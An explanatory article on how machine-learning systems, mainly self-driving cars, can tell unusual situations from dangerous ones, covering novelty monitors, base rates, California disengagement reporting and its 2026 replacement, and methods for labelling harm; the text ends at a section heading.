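# How AI systems learn which unusual situations are dangerous

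## Unusual is not the same as dangerous

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, called training data. The software in a self-driving car learns from many recorded drives what pedestrians, lorries and traffic lights look like and how road users tend to move. No collection of drives includes everything, so the car will eventually encounter something unfamiliar, such as a horse-drawn hearse or a man in a bear costume. Engineers can add a *monitor*, a program that watches another system while it runs and can raise an alarm. One common kind compares each input with the training data and raises the alarm when the two differ too much.

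Most unusual things on a road are harmless. If a car brakes for all of them, it stops too often, and the people who answer its alarms no longer take them seriously. But a car that learns to ignore unusual things will eventually ignore a dangerous one, such as a mattress in the fast lane. Engineers want a system that ranks unusual situations by their likely consequences, which is a different task from detecting them.

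### Terms

An *anomaly* is an input or situation that departs from what is normal for the setting, whether or not it is dangerous. *Novelty* is how much an input differs from what the system has encountered before. An input can be novel without being an anomaly. For example, January snow is normal in Oslo but very novel to a self-driving car trained in Arizona. A *novelty score* measures how much an input differs from the training data, and a *threshold* is the score above which the system changes its behaviour.

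An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a different source or range of conditions than the training data. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime pictures. Every picture the drone takes at night is OOD, even one that shows only an empty street.

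Researchers use the terms for unusual inputs inconsistently. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and find that it overlaps with neighbouring fields, including anomaly detection and novelty detection, in ways that confuse even practitioners. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) gives the example of a system trained on horses, for which a zebra is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, use "anomaly" and "corner case" interchangeably and note that they occur on the street every day.

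Even "out-of-distribution" has no agreed precise definition, as Sinha and colleagues admit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the term's range with three kinds of traffic sign that a car with a sign reader built for Europe might misread. The first is a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions the reader's makers planned for. The second is a rare European sign, which is within those conditions but appears in too few training images. The third is a sign that appears in the training images but that the model still didn't learn well because of how the training went.

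None of the terms defined so far involves harm. A *hazard* is something in the situation that can cause harm, whether or not it is unusual. The *consequence* of a situation is the harm that would follow if no alarm sounded. A petrol tanker in the next lane is a hazard, but the consequence of driving past one is almost always nil. Consequence also depends on the system. A ladder lying in the road is serious only if, without an alarm, the car would drive over it. A *false alarm* is an alarm in a situation that would have ended without harm, and a *miss* is a harmful situation in which no alarm sounded.

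Some authors include harm in their definition of "anomaly". *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an anomaly in driving as a deviation that leads to potential hazards or system failures, on the grounds that harmless oddities are of little interest where safety is at stake. This makes labelling easy, because a simulated drive counts as anomalous if it ends in a crash or off the road. But it leaves no term for harmless oddities, which set off many of the false alarms.

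### Two separate questions

Whether a situation is unusual and whether it would end in harm are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations, all of which occur in everyday driving.

| | No harm would follow | Harm would follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | The car ahead slows for a red light, and the self-driving car slows behind it. | The self-driving car starts a turn across traffic after misjudging the speed of an oncoming car. |
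| **Unusual** | A man in a bear costume stands on the pavement. | A mattress slides off a van on the motorway, and the self-driving car does not treat it as an obstacle. |

A novelty score separates the top row from the bottom row. Safety depends on the columns.

Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, built a set of 610 generated images on nearly the same plan, with hazard in place of consequence. They took their definition of a hazard from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA: a source of potential physical harm under normal interaction. An anomaly, for them, is a breach of what one expects of a scene, such as an object in the wrong place. The set holds 213 safe images, 113 that are only anomalous, 111 that are only hazardous and 173 that are both. The labellers argued over borderline cases, where a misplaced object might or might not be risky, and threw out the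 images on which they could not agree. So the two questions are distinct, but the answer to either can be unclear. (Indukuri and colleagues wanted to know whether AI models that interpret images mix the two up, and found that they often do.)

The car industry uses a similar grid. The standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when no part has broken but the system cannot cope with the situation. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous or not. A scenario can be known to engineers and still be very rare. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the size of each area in the standard's diagram represents the number of scenarios in it. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and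 how bad the harm would be, so a small area can contain most of the risk.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, put the separation into mathematics. Their framework has one function for dissimilarity, which measures how far a state of the world lies from everything the agent has experienced. If the result exceeds a threshold, the state is novel. A separate function measures regret, the loss from the action the agent took minus the loss from the best action it could have taken:

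regret = loss(action taken) − loss(best action)

A situation can become more unusual without becoming more dangerous. Boult and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a standard toy problem in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Their program chose each push by simulating what would happen next, and they changed the physics without correcting the simulation. The further the true force of a push was from the assumed one, the worse the program's predictions became and the higher the measured novelty rose, but the program still balanced the pole almost as well as before. It failed only at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it knocked the pole over at once.

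In this framework, a system can compare an input with its records as soon as the input arrives, but it can measure regret only after the event. That may be partly why novelty is such a tempting stand-in for danger.

The same gap appears with current AI agents. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs that play arcade games or run a simulated online service, then altered the environment and recorded which programs failed. A general-purpose monitor learned the usual range of each recorded quantity from 20 normal runs per program. In three of the five settings, it missed 0% to 18% of the failures and seldom raised an alarm when nothing had changed. But when the environment had changed and the program still worked, it raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of cases. A much cruder rule, which raised an alarm when a program's successes fell below half their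 normal average, missed 7% to 9% of the failures and flagged at most 11% of the working programs. This rule has the advantage of measuring the damage directly, but it can't raise an alarm until the damage has begun.

Novelty still carries information. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a good OOD detector as proof that a system is safe, and they point out that an OOD input is not necessarily unsafe. They also note that engineers' arguments for a system's safety cover only the conditions they intended it for. An unfamiliar scene therefore removes a reason for confidence, which is weaker than giving a reason to expect harm.

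### What rare harm does to an alarm

The *base rate* is how often harm occurs among the situations considered, whether or not an alarm goes off. When it is very low, an alarm that looks accurate can be wrong nearly every time it goes off. An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect.

Suppose a fleet of cars passes through 1,000,000 situations. 10,000 are unusual, and 10 of the unusual ones would end in harm. A novelty alarm fires on 95% of the unusual situations and 1% of the ordinary ones. That makes 9,500 alarms from the unusual situations and 9,900 from the 990,000 ordinary ones, or 19,400 in all. If the alarm fires as reliably on harmful situations as on other unusual ones, it catches 9.5 of the 10 on average, so about 1 alarm in 2,000 comes from a situation that would end in harm.

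A better novelty detector would barely help. Even one that flagged every unusual situation and no ordinary ones would raise 10,000 alarms for 10 harmful cases.

A second stage could examine only the situations behind those 19,400 alarms and estimate whether harm would follow. If it kept 90% of the harmful cases and 2% of the rest, about 396 alarms would remain, and about 1 in 46 would be real.

| | Alarms | Harmful cases caught, of 10 | Real alarms |
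|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty alarm | 19,400 | 9.5 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Perfect novelty alarm | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Novelty alarm with second stage | about 396 | about 8.6 | about 1 in 46 |

The second stage misses about one more harmful case. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of harmful situations that set off the alarm and *f* the share of harmless ones that do, then

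share of alarms that are real = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is 1 in 100,000, as here, false alarms dominate the formula unless *f* is also tiny. Raising *d* from 95% to 100% makes almost no difference.

In computer security, break-ins are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, of which 20 come from break-ins. If a detector catches all 20, about two-thirds of its alarms are real when it falsely flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, but only about 2% are real when it flags 1 in 1,000. Axelsson expected that at the higher rate nobody would care when the alarm went off. He also mentions burglars' lore that the best time to defeat an ordinary electronic alarm is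 during the working day, when false alarms have made the guards lax.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) had already made this argument about car collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming, and drivers dislike false warnings.

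A detector's test results can hide all this. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a detector for runs in which an AI agent quietly fails at its task. About 98% of its flags were correct on their test data, but 87% of those runs were failures, a higher share than any real deployment would have. At the same setting, the detector catches 63% of failures and flags 10% of good runs. A quarter of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% failed. They advise choosing the threshold by how many alerts the staff can handle.

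All 10 harmful cases in the invented example are unusual, but real roads also have harmful situations that look ordinary, such as a misjudged turn across traffic. Suppose another 10 of the million situations were harmful but looked ordinary. The novelty alarm fires on 1% of ordinary situations, so it would catch, by chance, about one of these cases in every ten million situations. Novelty alarms are not designed to catch such cases, and a second stage that sees only the situations an alarm flags cannot recover the ones it misses.

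The example also assumes that the second stage already exists, but building it is most of the work. Engineers first need records of enough unusual situations to include some that went badly. They label which situations led to harm and judge which others would have if a human had not stepped in. They then use the labelled records to build a score that ranks new situations by likely consequence. The system also needs a response to a high score, which may be a *fallback*, a cautious action such as slowing, stopping or asking a human. Finally, the engineers decide how much each new encounter, usually a harmless one, should change the score.

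## What self-driving disengagement records show

From 2014 until the rules changed in 2026, companies that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report their disengagements to the state. A *disengagement* occurs when the self-driving system switches off or a human takes over during a drive. The reports are of limited use for teaching a system which situations are dangerous. Each one marks a moment when a person or the software decided that the car should not carry on, but it includes little about the situation and nothing about the harm it would have led to.

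### What a record contained

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collected disengagement reports once a year. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes a reportable event as either a failure of the technology or a situation in which the test driver had to take control for the car to operate safely. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old requirement more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. So it was never entirely clear whether a precautionary takeover had to be reported.

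*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) lists the nine fields that a disengagement record had by 2023: the company, its permit number, the date, the vehicle's identification number, whether the car could operate without a driver, whether a driver was present, who started the disengagement (the self-driving system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger), the type of road, and a description of the cause. No field recorded how close the car came to a crash. Companies reported collisions separately.

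The description was the only place to record the scene, and many companies wrote very little there. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) reproduces some examples. Apple wrote "Motion planning timed out" and Uber wrote "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion". EasyMile, which makes driverless shuttles, reported that its software had detected a collision hazard ahead and made an emergency stop, but didn't say what the hazard was.

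Companies drove over 9 million test miles in California between December 1, 2024 and November 30, 2025, the last full year of reports, according to the California DMV's press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). That was about twice the 4.5 million miles of the year before, reported in the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). According to a California State Assembly paper, 4.192 million of the 9 million miles were driverless.

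The February release gives no total for disengagements. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a statement by Consumer Watchdog, gives the state's 2025 figures for three self-driving car developers. Consumer Watchdog is an advocacy group that opposes Uber's plans to limit its own liability.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
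| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro drove about 3% of the three companies' miles and had 56% of their disengagements. Its disengagement rate was about 30 times Waymo's, but that doesn't show its cars were 30 times as dangerous, because the California DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. The reports also leave out commercial service, because companies did not have to report disengagements for driving under a deployment permit. Waymo, the state's largest operator, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly paper, so most of its driving probably left no disengagement record.

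### What researchers extracted

The main published analyses cover reports from 2014 to 2023. Their numbers are out of date because the software has changed a great deal and Cruise, one of the companies that appear most often in them, has lost its permits for driverless testing and commercial service. The analyses are still useful for showing how much information the records contain.

Zhang and colleagues studied the reports from 2014 to 2020. Many of the early ones were scanned documents in formats chosen by each company, so the researchers first used software to turn the scans into text. They dropped descriptions of fewer than five words and excluded Apple and Uber, whose records repeated the same wording. That left 14,282 records. Three student workers marked the words that described a cause or an effect, and sorted the causes into nine categories. The researchers then trained a language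 model on these labels. It scored 0.90 out of 1 at marking causes and effects, on a measure that penalises both missed words and wrongly marked ones.

Their breakdown by cause covers 9,511 disengagements. Test drivers started 82% of them, and 76% were traced to a fault in the self-driving system, such as a planning error. The driver was the cause in 1,534 cases, about a fifth of the disengagements that drivers started, typically because the driver felt uncomfortable with what the car was doing. The environment caused only 223, about 2%. These shares depend on which records the researchers kept. For example, restoring Uber's precautionary takeovers would raise the drivers' share.

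The 2% may understate how often strange surroundings cause trouble, because most of the categories name a part of the system, such as perception, planning or control. If a car failed to recognise a mattress on the road, the record would probably be filed under "perception", along with every case where the system detected an ordinary car late. A researcher collecting unusual scenes would have to look for them in these other categories, where a record usually describes the event in a single sentence.

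A more basic problem in Ward's study of the 2023 reports was that the 6,584 records from 21 companies contained only 312 different descriptions, because each company tended to reuse stock sentences. Ward used a program to find groups of words that tend to occur together, then sorted the descriptions into eight clusters by the mix of words they contained. One cluster, for cars that departed from expected safe behaviour, held 3,566 records, or 54% of the total. In 1,926 of these, the companies blamed a wrong prediction that led to a poor motion plan.

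A large category may reflect how self-driving cars fail, or it may come from one company that pasted the same sentence many times, since each description appears in 21 records on average. Missing detail also limits other uses of the records. Ward mentions an attempt to turn the reports up to 2022 into virtual driving tests, which found that many records did not contain enough information to reconstruct the situation.

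Hong and colleagues ignored the descriptions and studied the timing. They took the reports of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019 and treated disengagements as events that recur at a changing rate. In their model, the expected rate of disengagements for car *i* on day *t* is

rate for car *i* on day *t* = baseline rate on day *t* × miles car *i* drove that day

The baseline is the number of disengagements per thousand miles, and it is the same for all of a company's cars. If it falls over time, the cars are going further between disengagements, whether or not the company's total mileage has grown.

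| Company | Cars | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Per thousand miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191 | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98 | 58 | 0.593 |

The baseline disengagement rate fell for every company but Zoox, where it stayed at about 0.6 per 1,000 miles. Waymo and Cruise ended the period at about 0.05, or one disengagement every 20,000 miles. Pony AI's rate fell from about 10 to 0.1, although all of its early disengagements came from two cars that had driven very little. Hong and colleagues plausibly conclude that the technology was becoming more reliable. But the rate would also fall if drivers grew more relaxed about intervening or the company moved to easier roads, and the researchers had no data on speed or type of road to rule this out.

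The reports from 2015 to 2017 also included the driver's reaction time. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reviews several studies that put the average between 0.83 and 0.87 seconds, faster than the average braking reaction time of 1.13 seconds in an ordinary car. However, the DMV measured the time from the moment the car alerted the driver to a failure. If a car misreads a scene without detecting the error, it gives no alert, and the driver has to notice the problem unaided. The reaction times don't cover that case, which matters most for unfamiliar situations. Researchers also expected reaction times to lengthen as drivers came to trust the cars.

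### Why the counts mislead

A takeover happens when a person or the software judges that something is wrong and acts on it. The disengagement reports give the number of takeovers, but not how many responded to a real problem or how many harmful situations passed without one.

Many takeovers are precautionary, because companies tell test drivers to avoid crashes and a sensible driver takes over well before a crash is certain. The number of takeovers therefore depends partly on how cautious the drivers are. Suppose companies A and B run identical cars on identical routes, and each meets ten situations in which the car would crash if left alone. A's cautious drivers take over 1,000 times and prevent all ten crashes. B's drivers take over 50 times and prevent nine. Judged by takeovers, B's record looks 20 times better than A's, even though one of B's cars crashed.

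Companies also differed in what they reported. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, each company had to decide for itself what counted as a disengagement. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" for the same reason.

Disengagement rates also depend on where the cars drive, but a thousand miles in the centre of San Francisco count the same as a thousand miles in a quiet suburb. Crowe (2021) reported in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* that Waymo's test cars went 29,945 miles between disengagements in 2020. By 2025 the figure had dropped to 19,234, even though Waymo was by then providing over a million passenger trips a month in California. It seems unlikely that the cars had become worse. Waymo may have been using its test permit for harder areas or newer software, but the counts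 don't show whether it was.

The most serious gap is that nobody recorded what would have happened without the takeover. A driver might take over because a man in a bear costume is standing on the pavement, or because the car is about to hit a mattress. Both can appear as "driver took over, perception issue", yet only one belongs among the dangerous cases. (Engineers can try to fill the gap by simulating the rest of the drive.)

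Crash statistics also reveal little about how many crashes human takeovers prevented. A study that Song and colleagues cite found that 1 in 178 disengagements in the early years led to a crash, but this counts only crashes that happened despite the takeover. They also did their own analysis of 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself. When a disengagement appeared in the sequence of events, a collision came immediately afterwards 68% of the time. This figure is so much higher because the analysis included only sequences that ended in a crash, leaving out the thousands of disengagements that did not. Song and colleagues caution that crash rates from test drives do not reflect the systems' true safety, because human operators were there to intervene.

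### The 2026 replacement

The California DMV came to share some of these doubts, writing that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had pressed for the change and collectively opposed expanding the old reports. They argued that counting routine deactivations was a burden and that other measures were more relevant to safety. The DMV agreed. It wanted data on how well the systems perform that wasn't skewed by how cautious a company's drivers are.

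California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the state had approved the new rules on April 28, 2026. Some provisions took effect immediately. The new duties to report system failures, immobilisations, hard braking and mileage begin 120 days after the rules' effective date. If the rules took effect on the day they were approved, these duties began on August 26, 2026. Most of the reports are monthly instead of yearly.

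California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the rules for testing, defines the three new kinds of event:

- A *system failure* is a malfunction that prevents the self-driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". Companies must report each one that leads a test driver to take over.
- An *immobilisation* happens when a driverless car stops in a travel lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.
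- A *braking event* is hard braking by the self-driving system on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The car must lose at least 3 metres per second of speed and slow at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

The records will be more detailed and harder for companies to filter. A system-failure report includes the time of the event and its coordinates to four decimal places, which locates it within about ten metres. Researchers could use this to look up the type of road and its speed limit, which Hong and colleagues lacked. The DMV may also ask for camera footage and other sensor data from up to 30 seconds before the event. Companies must report a system failure whatever a simulation predicts, so they can't leave one out by arguing that no crash would have followed.

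The word "malfunction" is ambiguous. Suppose a test car approaches a mattress on the motorway. Its cameras work and its software runs as designed, but the software classifies the mattress as harmless, and the test driver steers around it. It is unclear whether this is a malfunction that the company has to report.

The disengagement reporting rule arguably covers unusual situations as well as broken parts. It says that system failures include situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", and it defines driving to include recognising and classifying objects, so failing to recognise a mattress could count as a system failure. The list of causes that companies must choose from also includes causes other than broken parts, such as the actions of other road users, weather and construction.

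The wording of the rule seems to favor leaving the incident out. The rule gives degraded driving as an example of a system failure, which it defines as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably on a sustained basis. A car that misreads one mattress for two seconds and drives perfectly for the rest of the day may not meet that definition. The rule also treats leaving the conditions the system was designed for as a separate reason for a human to take over, and only takeovers in response to a system failure go into these reports. A company could therefore defend leaving the mattress out, even though ISO 21448 exists to cover this type of danger.

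A takeover counts only if the driver acted "in response to" the failure, which is hard to establish in practice. The driver was responding to a mattress and had perhaps a second to act, and the car might have been about to brake. If the driver acts early enough, nobody sees the system fail, and the takeover looks precautionary. The DMV explicitly says that precautionary takeovers no longer count. Each company will therefore again have to decide which takeovers to report, which was one of the main faults of the old reports.

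| What happens | Old disengagement report | New reports |
|---|---|---|
| The software freezes and the test driver takes over. | Yes | Yes, as a system failure |
| The car misreads a mattress and the test driver steers around it. | Yes | Only if the company regards the misreading as a malfunction |
| The test driver takes over near a man in a bear costume, to be safe. | Yes by the DMV's account, but practice varied | No |
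| The car brakes hard for a plastic bag on a 45 mph road, then drives on. | No | Yes, as a braking event |
| A driverless car stops in its lane for a harmless object and staff have to fetch it. | Probably | Yes, as an immobilisation |

The new rules will therefore produce better records of false alarms than of dangers that a driver averted. An immobilisation report includes how many minutes the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks, so it gives some idea of the harm excessive caution can cause. But if a remote assistant only advises the car to continue, the stop doesn't seem to count as an immobilisation.

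A braking report must give the type of object that the system thought it was braking for, and one of the permitted answers is "no recognized object". It also gives the distance to the object and the closing speed, from which anyone can work out how urgent the situation was:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

A car that is 20 metres from an object and closing at 10 metres per second would reach it in 2 seconds. Recording this time is more useful than recording a stock sentence, but it measures only how soon the car would have reached the object. The time is the same for a plastic bag and a concrete block at the same distance and closing speed. The rule also doesn't cover slower streets, or a car that should have braked and didn't.

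Precautionary takeovers would have helped with that last case, because each one records when a trained person watching the road judged that a scene looked dangerous. Most were probably false alarms, and the DMV is right that their number is a poor measure of safety. But a few mark the moments just before a car would have driven into something its software had not interpreted correctly, and if nothing counts as a malfunction, there may be no public record of those moments. Companies can still log precautionary takeovers for their own use, but outside researchers will have to look for such cases elsewhere.

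## Making labels of harm when harm is rare

A company with its own takeover records still has to work out which takeovers prevented harm. To train a model, engineers need to *label* each recorded situation by whether harm would have followed without the takeover. Nobody can observe this once a human has stepped in, so engineers have to estimate it or use something easier to measure instead.

### Simulating the rest of the drive

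The most direct method is to simulate the drive that the human interrupted. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. They used four steps:

1. They took the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, gave the recorded sensor data to the same version of the software, and computed the path the car would have followed.
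2. They compared this path with the recorded movements of other road users. If the two never overlapped, they counted no contact.
3. If they did overlap, the researchers replaced the other road user's recorded movements with those of a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from what the car hit, the speed of the impact and its angle.

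The third step is necessary because other people might have reacted differently if the operator had not taken over. Suppose the Waymo car starts to slow for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the operator takes over to keep up speed. The driver behind has no reason to brake, so the recording shows that car continuing at the same speed. If the simulation let the Waymo car slow but replayed the recorded motion of the car behind, that car would run into it, though a real driver would probably have braked.

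The study counted 29 simulated contacts and 18 actual ones. One of the actual contacts happened during a further 65,000 miles that the cars drove with nobody at the wheel.

| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of minor injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of minor injury, with an airbag going off | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |

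More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. With 29 simulated contacts, that implies at least 29,000 disengagements, counting every time the self-driving mode switched off for any reason. A takeover on its own is therefore a very poor label of harm. The simulated contacts also tended to be worse than the actual ones, with 13 of the 29 carrying some risk of injury compared with 4 of the 18. This suggests that the operators were preventing some of the more serious collisions.

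The labels depend heavily on how the simulation models other road users. Real drivers vary in how quickly they react, but Waymo's model produced a single fixed response to each situation. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped, but the two cars still collided at 29 mph because the researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. If they had assumed an alert driver, the event might have counted as harmless. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the model can also miss real collisions, since a driver who avoids the collision in simulation might have been distracted in reality. They suggest giving each event a probability instead. For example, if the collision happened in 3 of 10 runs with different reaction times, the label would be 0.3.

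The second step also needs a record of whatever the car might hit, so a mattress that the software had treated as harmless could go unnoticed unless someone reviewed the scene. And the 6.1 million miles produced no severe injuries, actual or simulated, so a model trained on these labels would have no examples of the worst outcomes.

### Near misses

Outside researchers rarely have a company's driving software, so they can't run this kind of simulation. Many count near misses instead, which are far more common than crashes. One standard measure is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. A researcher might label every event with a time to collision below a chosen threshold as dangerous.

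But two events with the same time to collision can end very differently. Suppose that in both cases below the obstacle is stationary, and the car starts to brake after one second, slowing at 7 metres per second squared.

| Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 2 s | The car stops about 3 m short. |
| 60 m | 30 m/s | 2 s | The car hits the obstacle at about 22 m/s (49 mph). |

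Time to collision doesn't reflect the fact that the distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed. It also leaves out what the car would hit and at what angle, both of which Waymo's researchers needed to estimate injury. It can also miss danger altogether. If a car is following two metres behind a lorry at the same speed, its time to collision is infinite until the lorry brakes, because the gap isn't shrinking.

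Some obstacles have no clear edge to measure to. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Waymo dataset of rare driving situations, gives the example of a flock of birds.

Large fleets often record only how the car moved. *Proactive Road Safety Intervention in Australia* (2026) uses data from more than 700,000 connected vehicles, whose accelerometers picked up harsh movements, near misses and collisions. These are driving patterns, not verified crashes. The researchers also removed the 1% of events with the strongest forces to keep the statistics consistent. That is reasonable when mapping risky stretches of road, but it would be a bad way to label harm, because the strongest forces probably include many of the real crashes.

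*Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* (2025) uses data from 354 fleet drivers in Ireland, covering 287,511 trips and 8.1 million kilometres. Its signals include harsh braking, harsh acceleration, speeding and warnings from a camera-based driver-assistance system. All the drivers got feedback on their driving and quarterly coaching, so the data describe people who knew the fleet was monitoring them. Signals like these also depend on somebody reacting, so a driver who brakes hard for a plastic bag produces an event, but one who passes ten centimetres from a cyclist without noticing may not.

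Video lets researchers check what happened. The Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology has an archive of over 220,000 dashcam clips of near-accidents, each covering about 10 seconds before a trigger and 5 seconds after. *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025) uses 1,000 of them, with about 143 from each of seven types of risk. *SAVeD* (2025) uses social-media videos from cars with driver-assistance systems. It includes 602 near misses and 477 events that were neither collisions nor near misses, such as perception errors.

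A model can learn from either collection what danger looks like, but not how often it occurs, because the Japanese researchers chose equal numbers of each type of risk and people presumably post the videos they find most striking. Near-accident clips also contain few of the uneventful encounters that a model needs to learn that most odd things are harmless.

### Learning from disagreements and takeovers

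Engineers can also train a model to predict when a human would have acted differently from the car, which avoids having to work out what would have happened. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, did this without any takeovers. They split about 150,000 sequences of people driving in Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained a driving model on the first part to predict the human's steering and speed from video. They then ran it on the second part, because a driving model makes unusually few mistakes on the data it learned from. They marked where it disagreed with the human and trained a second model to predict those disagreements. They tested both models on the third part.

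A scene counted as "hazardous" if the driving model's steering or speed differed from the human's by more than a set amount at any point in the next two seconds. The strictest definition allowed differences of up to 5 degrees in the steering wheel and 2 km/h in speed, and the loosest allowed 10 degrees and 5 km/h. The researchers let the second model choose which quarter of the driving to hand to a human. Compared with handing over at regular intervals, this was 19% better by their measure of safety under the strictest definition and 154% better under the loosest. They think small irregularities in the recorded steering and speed may have dominated the strictest labels.

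A disagreement between the model and the human driver may be harmless. The model failed most often at junctions, partly because it had no planned route and couldn't know which way the human would turn. If it expected a left turn and the human went right, the scene was labeled hazardous even when both turns were safe. The opposite error, labeling a dangerous scene safe, is worse, and it happens when the human and the model agree because both overlook the same danger.

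Tesla has proposed a similar method, which it calls shadow mode, for finding rare events in its fleet. Software compares what it would have done with what the human driver did. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, note that the literature gives no details of how the method works.

Christopher Kuhn, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and BMW, and his colleagues developed models that learn from disengagements themselves. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* describes the basic method, which uses sensor data from up to ten seconds before each disengagement. The model's only inputs are basic information about the car's motion and the number of objects detected, so the method doesn't require knowledge of how the driving software works. Public disengagement reports don't include sensor recordings, so the researchers used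 BMW's own test drives. For *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, they had more than 2,600 disengagements from over six months of driving.

Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, compared several inputs for predicting failures. A model using the car's motion was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% for one using its planned path and 85.1% for one using camera images. Combining all three inputs raised accuracy to 89.1%. Seven seconds ahead, the combined model predicted over 86% of failures and raised a false alarm in fewer than 15% of the successful sequences.

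Seven seconds is useful warning. But if only one in 1,000 stretches of driving ended in a disengagement, then at those rates about one alarm in 175 would come before a disengagement. Most disengagements also would not have ended in harm.

The label in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* also covers both automatic safety measures and human takeovers. In a university press release (TUM, 2021), Kuhn said an advantage of the method is that each "potentially critical situation" on a test drive gives the model one more case to learn from. Nobody checks whether the situation was in fact critical, so a model trained on human takeovers learns what makes test drivers worry as well as what is dangerous.

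A small calculation shows how far this can distort a ranking. For any type of scene,

share of encounters with a takeover = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *w*

where *h* is the share of encounters that would end in harm, *a* is the share of those in which the driver takes over, and *w* is the share of harmless encounters in which the driver takes over anyway. With invented numbers for two scenes:

| Scene | *h* | *a* | *w* | Encounters with a takeover |
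|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a bear costume on the pavement | 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| Turn across oncoming traffic | 2% | 90% | 1% | 2.8% |

A model that predicted takeovers perfectly would rate the bear costume about ten times as dangerous as the turn, although only the turn ever leads to harm. More data of the same kind would not correct this. Engineers would have to separate the two causes of a takeover, for example by simulating the rest of each drive. By Waymo's figures, that would leave them with fewer than one harmful example per 1,000 disengagements.

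### Searching a fleet's recordings

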